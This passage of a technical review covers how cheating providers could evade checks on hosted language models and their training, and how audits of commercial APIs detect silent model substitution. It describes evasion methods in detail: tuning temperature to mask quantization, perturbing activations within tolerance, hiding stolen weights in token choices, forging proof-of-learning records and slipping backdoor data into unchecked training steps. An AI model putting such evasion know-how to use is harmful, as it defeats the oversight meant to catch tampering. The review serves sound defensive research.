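Karvonen and colleagues tried one simple attack on a check that takes less compute and needs no shared seed. This check measures how improbable the prover's tokens are on average. Quantizing a model makes its tokens slightly less probable under the verifier's model, and lowering the temperature makes them more probable, so a cheating provider can balance the two. With the temperature tuned this way, the check did little better than chance at catching 4-bit weights in Llama 3.1 8B.

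The shared-seed check still caught them. Changing the temperature changes which token is selected under a given seed, so the average gap rose slightly, from 0.04 to 0.05. This is a good argument for sharing the seed, but it is a weak test of the tolerance because the attack targeted the other score. Nobody has published a version that tries to minimize the token gaps.

Knowing the verifier's rule helps a cheater more when the tolerance is loose. *Threshold Choice, Not Sample Size, Bounds Trustless Verification* (2026) studies workflows in which the verifier reruns a task and compares the meaning of the two texts. Its best-informed cheater reran the task five times, worked out the threshold the verifier was likely to use, and submitted whichever of four candidate answers was closest to those reruns. Having the verifier rerun the task more often changed the outcome in only one of 15 trials.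 One submitted text swapped the order and dates of two Civil War battles but still scored as close to a correct version. The measure mostly reflects what a text is about, and more samples don't help when tampering barely changes the measure.

Some schemes leave tampering possible but make it take more computation. *Committed SAE-Feature Traces for Audited-Session Substitution Detection in Hosted LLMs* (2026) describes a scheme in which providers must commit to a record of certain patterns in the model's activations before they learn which ones the verifier will ask about. On three models with about 2 to 9 billion parameters, every cheating strategy tested either failed the check or required running the real model for about as long as an honest provider would. This removes the motive to cheat for a provider who wants to save on computing. A saboteur may be willing to do that computation, and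 as noted earlier, no tolerance on activations can expose text the model didn't write.

### How much room the accepted tokens leave

Attack experiments can miss a better attack. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, avoid this problem by counting the tokens the verifier would accept. Their attacker controls the server and tries to steal the model by hiding its weights in the word choices of ordinary answers. At each position, the attacker can hide at most as many bits as the base-2 logarithm of the number of tokens accepted, which is zero bits for one token and one bit for two. Adding this up over a text limits how much any scheme can hide in it.

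On Qwen3-30B, the check limited hidden information to less than 0.5% of what the text could otherwise carry, with false alarms under 1%. Stealing a one-terabyte model would then take more than 200 days instead of about one. A looser threshold accepts more tokens, which reduces false alarms but lets a thief hide more information. Rinberg and colleagues improved this trade-off with a second test. About 0.1% of honest tokens received the worst possible score, and accepting every token with that score would have let the thief choose from the whole vocabulary. The second test classed a badly scored token as only suspicious if it was among the model's eight or so highest-ranked tokens, and as dangerous otherwise.

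A small amount of hidden information can still cause harm. Stealing a model takes trillions of bits, but putting a flaw in a program might take only a few well-placed choices. Rinberg and colleagues estimate that a tamperer has a real choice at about 2% of tokens, usually between two candidates. By the same branching calculation, a tamperer who could follow every branch of a 1,000-token answer would have about 400 million texts to pick from.

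The verifier can make that search harder by requiring a minimum response speed, which leaves the server less time to explore branches. Rinberg and colleagues prove a tighter limit for this case, assuming that near ties occur independently. They note that an attacker might find prompts that produce more near ties, but they tested 500 ordinary prompts and none designed to do this. Their guarantee also requires tamper-proof logs, an honest verifier and no other way to send data out. Cankaya cites this kind of hidden channel as a reason to remove unexplained rounding altogether, which would leave the attacker no choice of tokens.

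### Attacks on the activations

Yao and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on tighter tolerances by attacking their own scheme. The attacker knows the model, the input and every threshold, and can add a small change to the output of each operation, but can't alter the weights. The attacker tries to make the model pick a particular wrong token or label by repeatedly calculating which changes would most help the wrong answer overtake the original, taking a small step in that direction, and trimming any change that exceeds its tolerance.

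The targets had five levels of difficulty, set by how far each target's logit started below the winner's. The table shows results for the easiest fifth, for Qwen3-8B in 32-bit arithmetic. The last column shows the average share of the gap that failed attacks closed.

| Tolerance on each operation | Attacks that succeeded | Gap closed by failed attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-case bound | 12.6% | 18.9 logits |
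| Probabilistic bound | 2.4% | 7.3 logits |
| Half the probabilistic bound | 0.6% | 5.9 logits |
| Three times the measured differences | 0% | 2.05 logits |
| Twice the measured differences | 0% | 1.45 logits |
| The measured differences | 0% | 0.77 logits |

Tightening the tolerance weakened the attack, and the effect was even stronger for BERT-large, an older language model used here to classify text. Attacks on its easiest targets succeeded 58.6% of the time under the worst-case bound and never under the probabilistic one. An image classifier resisted the attacks even under the worst-case bound. With measured thresholds, none of the 1,250 attempts on each model succeeded at any of the three settings.

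The last column of the table shows that, with measured thresholds, the distance the attack covered grew almost in proportion to the tolerance, as the simple mathematical bounds would suggest. The attacks failed because the targets were too far away, not because the attack suddenly stops working at some tolerance. A gap of 0.77 logits was only 4.2% of the distance to the average target, which puts that target about 18 logits behind the top-scoring token. The model would almost never produce a token that far behind.

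A real tamperer would target tokens whose logits are closer together than those in the test. The gap between the top two tokens is usually much smaller, with a median of 3.0 logits in van den Bosch's measurements of Mistral-7B. At the threefold margin that Yao and colleagues actually use, the attack moved the gap by 2.05 logits, which would be enough to overturn many such choices. This comparison is rough because the models differ and two similar tokens may be harder to push apart than two unrelated ones. Still, the 0% success rate is very little evidence about whether attacks would fail on near ties, where a tamperer would start.

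A shift of that size is also far above the tolerance of about 0.01 per logit at which the earlier guarantees become strong. If the shift an attacker can cause keeps shrinking in proportion to the thresholds, reducing it to 0.01 would require thresholds about 40 times smaller than the largest honest differences, and honest provers would constantly fail the checks. The shift is hard to reduce because the attacker can add a new error, up to the threshold, at each of the model's thousands of operations.

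Comparing the final logits would help, because those of honest 32-bit runs typically differ by only about 0.00001. In the scheme of Yao and colleagues, a challenger would notice a shift of 0.77 and open a dispute. But the dispute would narrow to a single operation whose change is within its own tolerance, and the prover would win under the scheme's rules. A verifier could prevent this by also limiting the total difference in the logits and treating a breach of that limit as an offense, even when every operation is within its tolerance.

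### Why the number format matters so much

All of these attacks used 32-bit arithmetic, but most language models run in bfloat16. *Trusting What You Cannot See* tests its block-by-block check in both formats. It measures how much the recorded activations had to change to turn the model's answer into a chosen one or into any different one. Changes near the end of the model could be the smallest because they passed through fewer layers.

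In bfloat16, many of the successful changes were smaller than the verifier's recomputation error or close to it. That makes it nearly impossible to find a threshold that rejects the attacks but accepts honest work. In 32-bit arithmetic, the recomputation error shrank by three to four orders of magnitude and fell well below the smallest successful change. The researchers conclude that verifiers should require at least 32-bit precision for inference.

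This supports the earlier suggestion that Yao et al. and Shi et al. disagree largely because they used different number formats. Switching to 32-bit arithmetic lets the verifier set tighter tolerances, but the model runs more slowly and needs more memory.

*Trusting What You Cannot See* adds that even in bfloat16 the attack is hard to carry out, because the prover would have to solve an optimization problem for each request while the customer waits. The researchers rightly call this a practical obstacle and not a guarantee. The obstacle doesn't protect overnight batch jobs, or prompts that the tamperer can predict and prepare for.

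### Attacks nobody has tried

Yao and colleagues targeted only the next token. A longer attack could use its whole allowance at a token where two candidates are nearly tied and the choice changes the rest of the answer, or it could follow both branches and keep the better text. No published test combines a search over whole answers with changes to the activations, and the combination is likely to be stronger than either alone.

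Yao and colleagues propose a defense for near ties. The two sides would agree in advance on a rule, such as picking whichever tied token comes first in the alphabet, so that honest runs on different chips make the same choice. But the rule needs a cutoff for what counts as a tie, and that cutoff is a new weak point, because a tamperer who can slightly change the gap between two tokens' scores can push it across the cutoff as easily as across zero.

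The results of Yao and colleagues also do not show how much more computing an attack needs as the tolerance shrinks, because they stopped each attack when it no longer made progress. The results show how far one method can reach, but different starting points or a different optimizer might get further. No one has published an attempt to optimize a change to fit within the thresholds of Ong and colleagues' fingerprints, which have the loosest tolerance of the three checks.

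The scheme's penalties deter cheap cheating if they exceed the provider's savings divided by the chance of getting caught. At a 5% chance, the penalty must be more than 20 times the savings. For targeted tampering, Yao and colleagues assume that an effective attack costs far more than the provider's fee, so no rational provider would attempt it. That is reasonable for a provider whose only income is the fee, but someone who wants a flaw in a bank's software would weigh the cost of the attack against the flaw's value.

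## Experiments on checking training by repeating it

Tampering with training changes the model's weights, so it can affect every answer the model later gives, whereas tampering with inference affects one answer at a time. Training is also harder to check with a tolerance because each update starts from the weights the last one produced, so small differences between honest runs can grow over tens of thousands of steps.

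### How honest runs drift apart

In *Proof-of-Learning* (2021), Jia, Yaghini and colleagues measured this growth in ResNet-20, an image classifier with about 270,000 weights. They trained it for 200 passes through a standard set of photographs, or 78,000 steps, and then repeated the training from the same initial weights with the same images in the same order. For comparison, they measured the distance between two models trained independently from different random starts. Repeating a single step produced weights that differed from the original by at most about 0.1% of this distance. Repeating the whole run produced a difference of 96% of this distance, because of noise from hardware and software.

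If the errors from each step had added up in random directions, they would have reached about 0.1% × √78,000, or 28% of the reference distance. The much larger measured drift suggests that training magnifies earlier differences, because different weights lead to different updates. Deterministic software settings reduced the drift over the whole run to 57%, but they slowed training and lowered accuracy by more than a percentage point. For a larger classifier, ResNet-50, these settings did not reduce the drift.

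A verifier therefore can't just retrain the model and compare the finished weights, because a tolerance loose enough to accept an honest repeat of the training would also accept almost any model of the same design trained on the same data.

### Proof-of-learning

Jia and colleagues proposed checking the training in short segments. The prover saves checkpoints of the weights at regular intervals and records the data and settings used at each step. The verifier loads one checkpoint, repeats the steps up to the next, and accepts the segment if the resulting weights are within a threshold distance of the prover's. Each segment starts from the prover's saved weights, so the drift that occurs even in honest training can accumulate only within a segment.

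Jia and colleagues designed the scheme to settle disputes over who trained a model and to confirm that hired workers had done their share of the computation. Forging a training record therefore had to take at least as much computation as real training. To save work, the verifier checked only the few largest updates in each pass through the data, where they expected a forger's shortcuts to show up.

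The threshold must be larger than the honest drift and much smaller than the reference distance. They suggested the average size of a few updates as a rule of thumb.

### What fits inside the threshold

A threshold of that size leaves a lot of room. For ResNet-20, the reference distance is 71.4. Suppose training moves the weights about that far from where they started, and the updates point in random directions. Each update then has a length of about

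71.4 / √78,000 ≈ 0.26

If the updates all pointed the same way, a length of 0.0009 would be enough. Updates that partly undo each other could be longer than 0.26, so this is only a rough guide.

In *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*, Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022) tested the scheme with a threshold of 0.57, which is 0.8% of the reference distance. If the verifier applied this threshold to single steps, a prover who left the weights unchanged would pass, because they would be 0.26 from the honest result. Even an update of the right length in the opposite direction would pass, because it would end 0.51 from the honest result.

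With a threshold equal to one update, the prover could follow every declared update with an undeclared one of the same length, perhaps calculated from undisclosed data. Every segment would pass even though half the training was undeclared.

These additions can also accumulate, because the verifier starts each segment from weights that already contain the earlier ones. At a threshold of 0.8%, 125 additions in the same direction cover the distance between two unrelated models. At 0.1%, about the level of honest drift, covering that distance takes 1,000 additions, and the run has 78,000 steps.

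Even with a threshold of a tenth of an update, a tamperer could move the weights 0.1 × √78,000, or about 28 times, as far over the whole run as the declared training does. This is because the tamperer can point every addition the same way, as with the coordinated weight changes described earlier, while declared updates in random directions largely cancel out. To limit the additions to the same distance as the declared training, the threshold would have to be about 0.36% of an update. Honest provers would fail that test, because honest drift over one step is about 0.07, more than a quarter of the estimated update.

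This calculation gives the tamperer's best case, because later declared updates respond to the altered weights and may undo some of the tampering. Jia and colleagues also give the one-step drift to only one significant digit.

### False records that passed

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning*, were the first to report false records that took much less computation to produce than honest training. Fang and all seven of the original proof-of-learning researchers then examined their methods. One method had never worked for either team. Another worked on ResNet-50 when the verifier used 100-step segments and a threshold of 10% of the reference distance, but it failed when Fang and colleagues made both the segments and the threshold about ten times smaller.

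However, Fang and colleagues then used almost no computation to produce false records that passed at a threshold of 0.8%, even when the verifier checked every segment. The records passed because the threshold stayed the same however small the updates were. If the recorded update and the verifier's are both much smaller than the threshold, they can't differ by enough to fail, so passing is no evidence of training. Lowering a fixed threshold doesn't solve this, because a false record can contain even smaller updates, and honest steps start to fail.

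Fang and colleagues suggested scaling the threshold to the update instead. The verifier accepts a segment only if

distance between the two updates < α × length of the shorter update

With α = 1, the rule rejected every known kind of false record and still accepted five honest runs that used a learning rate (how far the weights move at each step) 100 times smaller than usual. The rule also limits the angle between the two updates to 60 degrees at α = 1 and about 6 degrees at α = 0.1. But at α = 1 the difference between the updates can still be almost as large as the update, so the rule does more to stop empty records than to limit undeclared training.

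They also proved that for any share of honest steps a verifier wants to accept, there is a smallest threshold that accepts that share. Nobody knows how to calculate this threshold, which depends on the current weights, the settings, the hardware and the software. Limiting how many false steps the verifier accepts also sets a largest allowable threshold. If that is below the smallest threshold needed for honest steps, no threshold meets both goals.

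Checking only the largest updates was a separate mistake, because the prover could influence which ones the verifier picked. Several later schemes instead pick segments at random after the prover has committed to its record.

The false records were used to claim credit for training that never happened, which is different from hiding a backdoor in an otherwise genuine run. Fang and colleagues also tried, without success, to construct records for an existing model in which every step was genuine, using less computation than training it would take. The successful attacks exploited the threshold and the choice of segments, so they don't discredit the idea of repeating training steps.

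### What shorter segments cost

Shorter segments reduce honest drift, which allows a lower threshold, and they make random checks more effective. Suppose a prover tampers with 1% of the ResNet-20 run and the verifier repeats a random 1% of it. If each segment is one pass through the data, the verifier checks two of the 200 segments and has a 2% chance of picking either of the two tampered ones. If each segment is a single step, the verifier can check 780 of the 78,000 segments with the same amount of recomputation and is almost certain to pick a tampered one.

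The drawback is the amount of storage the saved weights need. One 32-bit copy of ResNet-20's weights takes about 1.1 megabytes, so saving a copy after every pass takes about 216 megabytes, and saving one after every step takes 84 gigabytes. *OPEN-1B* describes a model with 1.6 billion weights, trained for roughly 85,000 steps. Saving its weights at every step would take about 550 terabytes, and saving them at every hundredth step would take 5.5 terabytes. Optimizers such as Adam keep two more numbers for each weight, and saving those as well triples these figures.

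Shorter segments also give a tamperer more separate allowances. Halving the length of each segment doubles the number of segments, so the total allowance over the run falls only if the threshold falls by more than half. If honest drift accumulates like a random walk, the threshold falls by 29% and the total rises by 41%. The total falls only if drift grows faster than linearly with the number of steps, as it can when training magnifies differences.

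Provers can store only some states and recreate the others when the verifier asks for them. The block-by-block system in *Trusting What You Cannot See* does this for layers as well as steps, because the storage needed to record every layer at every step grows with the number of layers times the number of steps.

Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026), in *SciCheck*, cut storage by a factor of 5 to 17 in another way. After each pass through the data, the prover publishes one hash covering all the checkpoints from that pass. The verifier then picks segments at random, and the prover keeps those and deletes the rest. But the verifier's chance of catching a false segment is guaranteed only if the prover doesn't learn which segments will be checked until the whole run is complete, since it may otherwise learn when it is safe to cheat.

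### Recording how each number was rounded

Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, removed the drift between GPUs instead of setting a tolerance for it. The prover and verifier calculate each layer in 64-bit arithmetic and round the results to 32 bits. The 64-bit results may differ in their last digits from one GPU to another, but rounding usually removes the difference.

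Rounding to 32-bit numbers fails when a value lies very close to the midpoint between two of them, because one GPU may round up and the other down. A few such mismatches were enough to make whole training runs diverge. The prover therefore logs which way it rounded each value that was not already close to a 32-bit number, and the verifier copies that choice if its own rounding would differ.

The verifier ignores the prover's rounding choice for values that the log marks as very close to a 32-bit number. The prover's GPU might compute a value slightly below that number and round up to it, while the verifier's GPU computes one slightly above and rounds down to it. The results already match, so copying the prover's "up" would push the verifier to the next number.

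Srivastava and colleagues tested every pairing of three types of NVIDIA GPU (the A40, Titan XP and RTX 2080 Ti), and the weights matched exactly in all cases. They trained ResNet-50 from scratch on photographs and fine-tuned the language model GPT-2 on Shakespeare. The table's whole-run figures follow from the dataset and batch sizes.

| | ResNet-50 | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of weights | 23 million | 117 million |
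| Compressed log per step | 96 MB | 20 MB |
| Log for the whole run | about 7.5 TB | about 43 GB |
| Corrections by the verifier per step | about 25 | about 21 |

Rounding and logging increased the prover's training time by 20–40% and the verifier's by 30–70%. Another limitation the researchers list is that higher-precision arithmetic is slower. They had not adapted the method to training spread across many machines, which is how developers train large models.

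The verifier needed only 20 to 25 corrections per step, so almost all of the log was unnecessary. When Srivastava and colleagues rounded off five or more additional bits, the GPUs' results matched without any corrections. Accuracy did not change, but training took longer.

The log also gives a dishonest prover some influence over the result. If the prover knows which GPU the verifier will use, it can choose the rounding direction wherever the two GPUs might round differently. At 25 such choices per step, the ResNet-50 run would allow about two million. Srivastava and colleagues argue that every resulting model still comes from the declared data and settings, so the prover could not install a backdoor of its choice. They also found that GPU differences change a model much less than reordering the training data does.

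This is a good argument that a prover can't plant an arbitrary backdoor. It is weaker against a prover who has the compute to train many variants and keep the one it likes best, much as a prover might try many random seeds during inference. The researchers leave open what properties a prover could obtain this way.

### Exact repetition without a log

*Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to reproduce the arithmetic without changing how the prover trains. The team worked out the order in which NVIDIA's matrix units add numbers, which way they round, and how they treat numbers very close to zero. An ordinary processor can then reproduce their matrix multiplications exactly. This worked on three generations of chips and in 16-bit and 8-bit formats. A verifier still has to match the rest of the training computation, including the order in which machines combine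 their results.

*CertiSum* (2026) makes training bit-identical across AMD and NVIDIA chips, and across different ways of dividing the work among them. It uses a 4-bit format and checks when a 32-bit total can hold the sum of the products exactly, so that the order of addition doesn't affect the result. Training with this method was often faster than ordinary bfloat16 training. The method resembles Jia and Rinard's earlier proposal to use widely spaced values.

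Once honest runs agree exactly, the verifier can compare hashes instead of using a distance threshold. *Verde* (2025) uses hashes to find the first training step on which two parties disagree, and *OPEN-1B* publishes a hash for every step. *ReplayAudit* (2026) exactly repeats selected parts of a fine-tuning run, and studies whether the recorded prediction errors and update sizes can help an auditor choose which parts to repeat.

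### Tighter tolerances on training

In *OVIG*, Su, Yao and colleagues (2026) keep the tolerance but apply it to gradients, which show how each weight should change to reduce the model's error, instead of to the weights themselves. They argue that tampering is harder to detect in the weights because the training procedure scales and clips gradients before applying them, which can shrink a suspicious difference.

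Su and colleagues also replaced the single distance with limits at many percentiles. A distance of 1 could mean that each of a million weights moved by 0.001, or that one weight moved by 1 and the rest stayed still. Percentile limits can distinguish these cases. The researchers set the limits using honest runs on ten GPUs. Under fixed settings, the check rejected fewer than 0.5% of honest segments. This rate rose to at most 1.1% when they reused the limits with other datasets, settings or GPUs.

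The check caught every case of four kinds of cheating: skipping part of a batch, reusing old updates, training in lower precision and altering the data. Su and colleagues also tried a tolerance-aware attack that changed the gradients to alter chosen predictions, but it never succeeded, even with segments of 2,000 steps. The same kind of attack sometimes succeeded against proof-of-learning's distance threshold, even with single-step segments.

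This is the best evidence so far that a better-designed tolerance can protect training. The system also needed about 2,000 times less storage with 2,000-step segments than with single steps, and overall it increased computation by 14.3%. But the result covers only one attack method and only fine-tuning, which usually takes far fewer steps than training from scratch and so gives small changes less time to accumulate. Su and colleagues exclude attacks on the optimizer's stored state, as well as tampering that leaves no detectable difference in the gradients. Gradient differences between honest runs were usually largest early in training, so limits set then may be looser than necessary later.

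Nguyen and colleagues still compare weights but measure the error relative to how far the weights moved during the segment, much as Fang and colleagues suggested. The verifier sets the tolerance by repeating segments of its own training run. They tested 2,700 runs of three small networks with 100,000 to 500,000 weights, and the system rejected between 0% and 4.4% of honest runs. The prover reversed some gradients, mislabeled data or invented parts of the record, but did not optimize its changes to stay within the tolerance.

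The experiments also tested whether summary statistics from the training run could replace repeating parts of it. Statistical detectors caught strong gradient tampering, but none could distinguish honest runs from invented ones that copied genuine statistics. Most of the system's accuracy came from repeating segments. Verification took 1.5 to 2.3 times as much computation as retraining the model once, mainly because the verifier had to train its own reference model.

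Random checks can miss rare tampering in training, as they can in inference. *OPEN-1B* warns that proof-of-learning could miss a backdoor planted with only a few training examples. If a prover slipped undeclared text into ten of the OPEN-1B model's 85,000 training steps, a verifier who repeated 1% of the steps would have about a 10% chance of repeating at least one of the ten. To have a 95% chance, the verifier would need to repeat about 26% of the steps.

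The tolerance also has to be tight enough to expose the change. Each step in that run averages the gradients from 1,152 passages of text. If those gradients point in unrelated directions, replacing one passage changes the average by about √2/√1,152, or 4% of the average's length. If they point in nearly the same direction, the change is closer to 0.1%. A tolerance of a tenth of the average gradient's length would miss the replacement in either case, but requiring an exact match would expose it whenever the verifier repeated that step.

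## What deployed services show about deniability

A provider whose output fails a check can blame its hardware. In the experiments described so far, the researchers did the tampering themselves, so they knew whether that excuse would be true. Customers of a real service usually know only that the answers differ from what they expected. Audits of such services suggest that rounding is seldom the best explanation for the differences. Settings, software faults and deliberate substitution are more likely, but outsiders can find them hard to tell apart.

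### Audits of commercial endpoints

In the summer of 2024, Gao, Liang and Guestrin audited 31 endpoints run by nine companies (*Model Equality Testing*, 2024). An endpoint is one model offered by one company. All 31 served versions of Llama, Meta's family of open-weight models, so the researchers could run the published weights themselves and compare the answers. They sent each endpoint 20 to 25 prompts, about ten times each, and measured how often two answers to the same prompt had the same character in the same position. If two answers from the same source, either the endpoint or the researchers' own copy, match noticeably more often than one answer from each, the endpoint is probably not running the published model in the usual way.

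An endpoint failed only if its answers differed from those of both a 32-bit and a 16-bit copy of the model, which allowed for ordinary rounding. Eleven of the 31 endpoints failed. With a false alarm rate of 1%, chance should have produced fewer than one failure. Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B was about as far from the published model as GPT-3.5 Turbo, which a different company had trained.

Gao and colleagues could not determine the causes. Quantization, further training, a hidden watermark or a wrongly implemented sampling setting could each make an endpoint fail. Perplexity's answers varied less than the published model's, which would fit a lower temperature but doesn't prove it. Only two of the nine providers had disclosed an optimization that would change outputs. One of them, Together AI, had disclosed quantization and passed every test. (Liang co-founded that company, as the paper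 declares.)

Later audits examined resellers. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, identified 17 "shadow APIs", which sell access to proprietary models such as GPT-5 without documenting where the answers come from. Researchers had used them in 187 academic papers. In late 2025, the team tested eight models on each of three popular shadow APIs, using a fingerprinting tool that compares a service's answers to selected questions with those of known models. The tool did not identify the advertised model on 11 of the 24 endpoints. It had a false alarm rate of 3% on models whose identity the team knew, so most of these mismatches are probably real.

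It is less certain which models the resellers were running. The tool matched two endpoints sold as GPT-5 to an open model with 9 billion parameters, yet they scored only 2 to 8 percentage points below the official GPT-5 on competition mathematics. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that such a small model should have done much worse. The Gemini 2.5 Flash endpoints from all three resellers passed the fingerprint test, but they scored about 37% on a medical exam, compared with 84% for the official service. The researchers guess that the resellers had cut back the model's reasoning to save money, but say their evidence does not establish intent.

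Lin, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways*, audited ten commercial gateways, which give customers access to many companies' models through one account. They too found silent substitutions, along with lost conversation history and charges that differed from the published prices. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) lists misconfiguration, cost control and misrepresentation as possible reasons for a substitution. A customer would receive the same answers in all three cases.

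### Honest settings that look like cheating

Many honest providers don't serve a model exactly as its developer released it. They choose a temperature, penalize repeated words or add their own instructions to the prompt, usually without documenting it. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) presents a test that tries to allow for these changes. It measures how improbable each answer is under the claimed model, adjusts for any shift in temperature that affects all the answers, and counts those that still look unusual. The threshold is high enough to accept each of 16 to 19 legitimate configurations.

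They tested 26 endpoints that they had reason to consider honest. When they left penalties out of the legitimate configurations, the test wrongly flagged the model developer's own endpoint in 27% of audits that used short answers. Including penalties reduced this to 3.5%. Another endpoint, whose provider openly adds its own instructions to prompts, still failed 79% of audits with short answers and 99% with longer ones. *AgentProv* (2026) also found that such instructions cause text-based tests to wrongly flag honest providers. It recommends checking which software tools a model calls, because small changes to the prompt rarely affect this.

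Accepting more settings in effect loosens the tolerance, which makes cheating harder to detect. Mei and colleagues simulated a provider who answered 10% of 200 requests with a closely related but different model. An adapted version of the test by Gao and colleagues, recalibrated to accept all the legitimate configurations, never caught this. The new test caught it in 33% to 100% of audits, depending on the models and the length of the answers. The one exception was a swap to the previous release of the claimed model, as served on its developer's own platform. The new test detected this swap in long answers at most 7% of the time, even when a quarter of the answers came from the older model.

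These tests use only text. The tests of inference checks showed that a verifier who has the declared model and can compare logits or activations needs far less data. But an undeclared setting can mislead that verifier too.

### Changes nobody explained

A user can also compare a service with its own past behavior. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, monitored 189 endpoints from ten providers over more than four months. Every hour they sent the single letter "x" and recorded the log probabilities of the most likely next tokens. These fluctuate even when nothing has changed, so they compared the average of 24 readings with the average of the next 24. They reported a change only if the difference was large and at least 12 standard deviations above its usual level.

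They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, or about one per endpoint every 14 months. All but three affected open-weight models. When they asked four providers about earlier changes, two did not reply and two said they could not share details, though one of these, Nebius, added that it makes changes regularly. The method can detect a single step of further training, but it can't distinguish a new model from new hardware or software.

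The method in the follow-up study, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026), needs only the tokens a model outputs. It uses prompts on which the model's two leading tokens are nearly tied, so a slight change to the model can make it output the same one every time. In 23 days of monitoring, 8 of 53 endpoints showed a lasting change. According to Together AI's public changelog, one of these changes occurred because the company had redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a newer 14-billion-parameter one. Another changelog entry may relate to two more.

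Outsiders have a confirmed cause for only one of the 45 changes in the two studies. The provider had replaced the whole model and publicly announced it, but a customer who missed the announcement might have suspected fraud. The other 44 changes may be just as innocent, but random noise is a poor explanation for any of them because the differences lasted and were large compared with the usual fluctuations.

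### Three infrastructure faults

Honest mistakes can also change outputs far more than rounding normally does. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) describes three faults that made its Claude models worse in August and September of that year.

The first sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. It began on August 5 and affected about 0.8% of that model's requests. A routine change to how the company distributed traffic then raised the share to 16% at the peak on August 31. About 30% of people using Claude Code, the company's programming tool, had at least one message go to the wrong server. On Amazon's cloud service, the share of misrouted requests never rose above 0.18%.

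The second fault came from a misconfiguration on servers with Google's TPU chips. It occasionally gave high probabilities to tokens that should almost never appear, so Thai or Chinese characters turned up in English answers.

The third began because the model computed token probabilities in bfloat16, but the compiler converted some operations to 32-bit arithmetic. The two formats sometimes produced different top tokens, and the most likely token could then drop out of consideration. When engineers removed an earlier workaround, they exposed a deeper problem in the fast, approximate method that selected the most likely tokens. Its effects depended on the batch size, on which operations ran before and after, and on whether debugging tools were switched on, so the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next.

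A dishonest provider might claim a fault much like this last one, in which a small rounding difference changed the output drastically and inconsistently. But Anthropic could support its explanation with dates, affected hardware and a specific piece of code. It could not reproduce the third fault on Sonnet 4 and undid the code change there only as a precaution, so even an honest provider with full access may be unable to explain every anomaly.

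The company's own quality tests missed the degradation, but random rechecks might have revealed it sooner. At the initial misrouting rate of 0.8%, a verifier who rechecked 373 random requests would have had a 95% chance of including at least one misrouted request. The recheck would have exposed the fault only if the wrong server changed the numbers by more than the tolerance.

Quality can decline without any numerical difference. In April 2026, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced a later round of complaints to three changes in the company's products. Anthropic had lowered the default amount of reasoning to make answers faster, added an instruction to keep answers short, and introduced a bug that repeatedly deleted the model's earlier reasoning. The system that runs the models was working normally, so a verifier who recomputed those answers from the prompts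 and settings that reached the model would have found no mismatch.

A difference beyond the tolerance is therefore evidence that something departed from the declaration, but it does not by itself establish intent. Suppose that among 1,000 providers, 10 are tampering and 20 have an honest fault, and that a check detects all 30 while falsely flagging 0.1% of the rest. About 31 providers would fail, and only about a third of them would be tampering. Eliminating false alarms would reduce the number that fail by only one. A tighter tolerance could reveal smaller deviations, but it would not distinguish tampering from honest faults.

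### How repeated measurement weakens the excuse

A provider can plausibly attribute one small difference to noise. Thousands of differences in the same direction are harder to explain that way, because random noise would average out.

Suppose a verifier has calibrated a measurement so that honest runs average zero with a standard deviation of 1. If the verifier sets an alarm that honest noise triggers 0.1% of the time, a single measurement must exceed 3.09 to trigger it. Tampering that adds a steady bias of 0.1 raises the chance of an alarm only from 0.10% to 0.14%, so a single measurement is very unlikely to reveal the tampering.

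The average of n independent measurements has a standard deviation of 1/√n, so the verifier can lower the threshold to 3.09/√n without causing more false alarms. To have a 95% chance of an alarm, the bias has to exceed this threshold by another 1.64/√n. This gives

n = ((3.09 + 1.64) / b)²

For b = 0.1, the verifier needs about 2,240 measurements. The threshold for their average is 0.065, about 47 times lower than for a single measurement. Repeating measurements therefore tightens the tolerance on their average without changing the tolerance on each one.

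The number of measurements needed rises quickly as the bias shrinks. A bias of 0.05 takes about 9,000, and one of 0.01 takes about 224,000. The formula also assumes that the verifier already knows the honest average. If the verifier has to estimate it from an equal number of its own runs, these counts double, and a bias of 0.1 takes about 4,480 measurements on each side.

A verifier who runs a separate test every hour at a 0.1% false alarm rate should expect about nine false alarms a year for each service. This is one reason to set a strict threshold, like the 12 standard deviations that Chauvin and colleagues used.

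### Where averaging fails

The 2,240 measurements have to be independent, but measurements from neighboring tokens often aren't. An unusual topic or a long prompt may affect the noise throughout an answer. If each answer has 200 tokens and the errors of any two tokens in it have a correlation of 0.05, the verifier needs about 11 times as many tokens (1 + 199 × 0.05), or roughly 24,500 tokens from 123 answers.

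Repeating the same prompt may add no information. If the order of addition stays the same, every repeat gives the same rounding error, so the verifier has to vary the inputs.

Tampering only on rare inputs is also harder to detect from the average. If a prover shifts one measurement in a thousand by one standard deviation, the average shifts by 0.001 standard deviations, and detecting that takes about 22 million measurements. Random audits of individual answers work better for rare triggers.

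Tampering can leave the average error at zero. For example, a prover might raise a logit in one answer and lower it in another, depending on which token it favors. If these changes average out, are independent of the noise and have a standard deviation of 0.1, they increase the variance by only 1%. For bell-shaped noise, a verifier needs about 450,000 measurements to detect that increase with the same error rates, 200 times as many as for a steady bias of the same size. If a prover makes only a few well-placed changes at near ties, they may not noticeably alter any such statistic.

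The prover may also be able to choose the noise level. If it moves to hardware that doubles the standard deviation of honest runs, the same tampering is half as large relative to the noise and takes four times as many measurements to detect.

Finally, a steady bias can have an innocent cause. A repetition penalty shifts thousands of answers consistently, and a different library or chip might too. Even when averaging rules out random noise, the provider can still say it was running a legitimate configuration that the verifier had not allowed for.

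### Narrowing the innocent explanations

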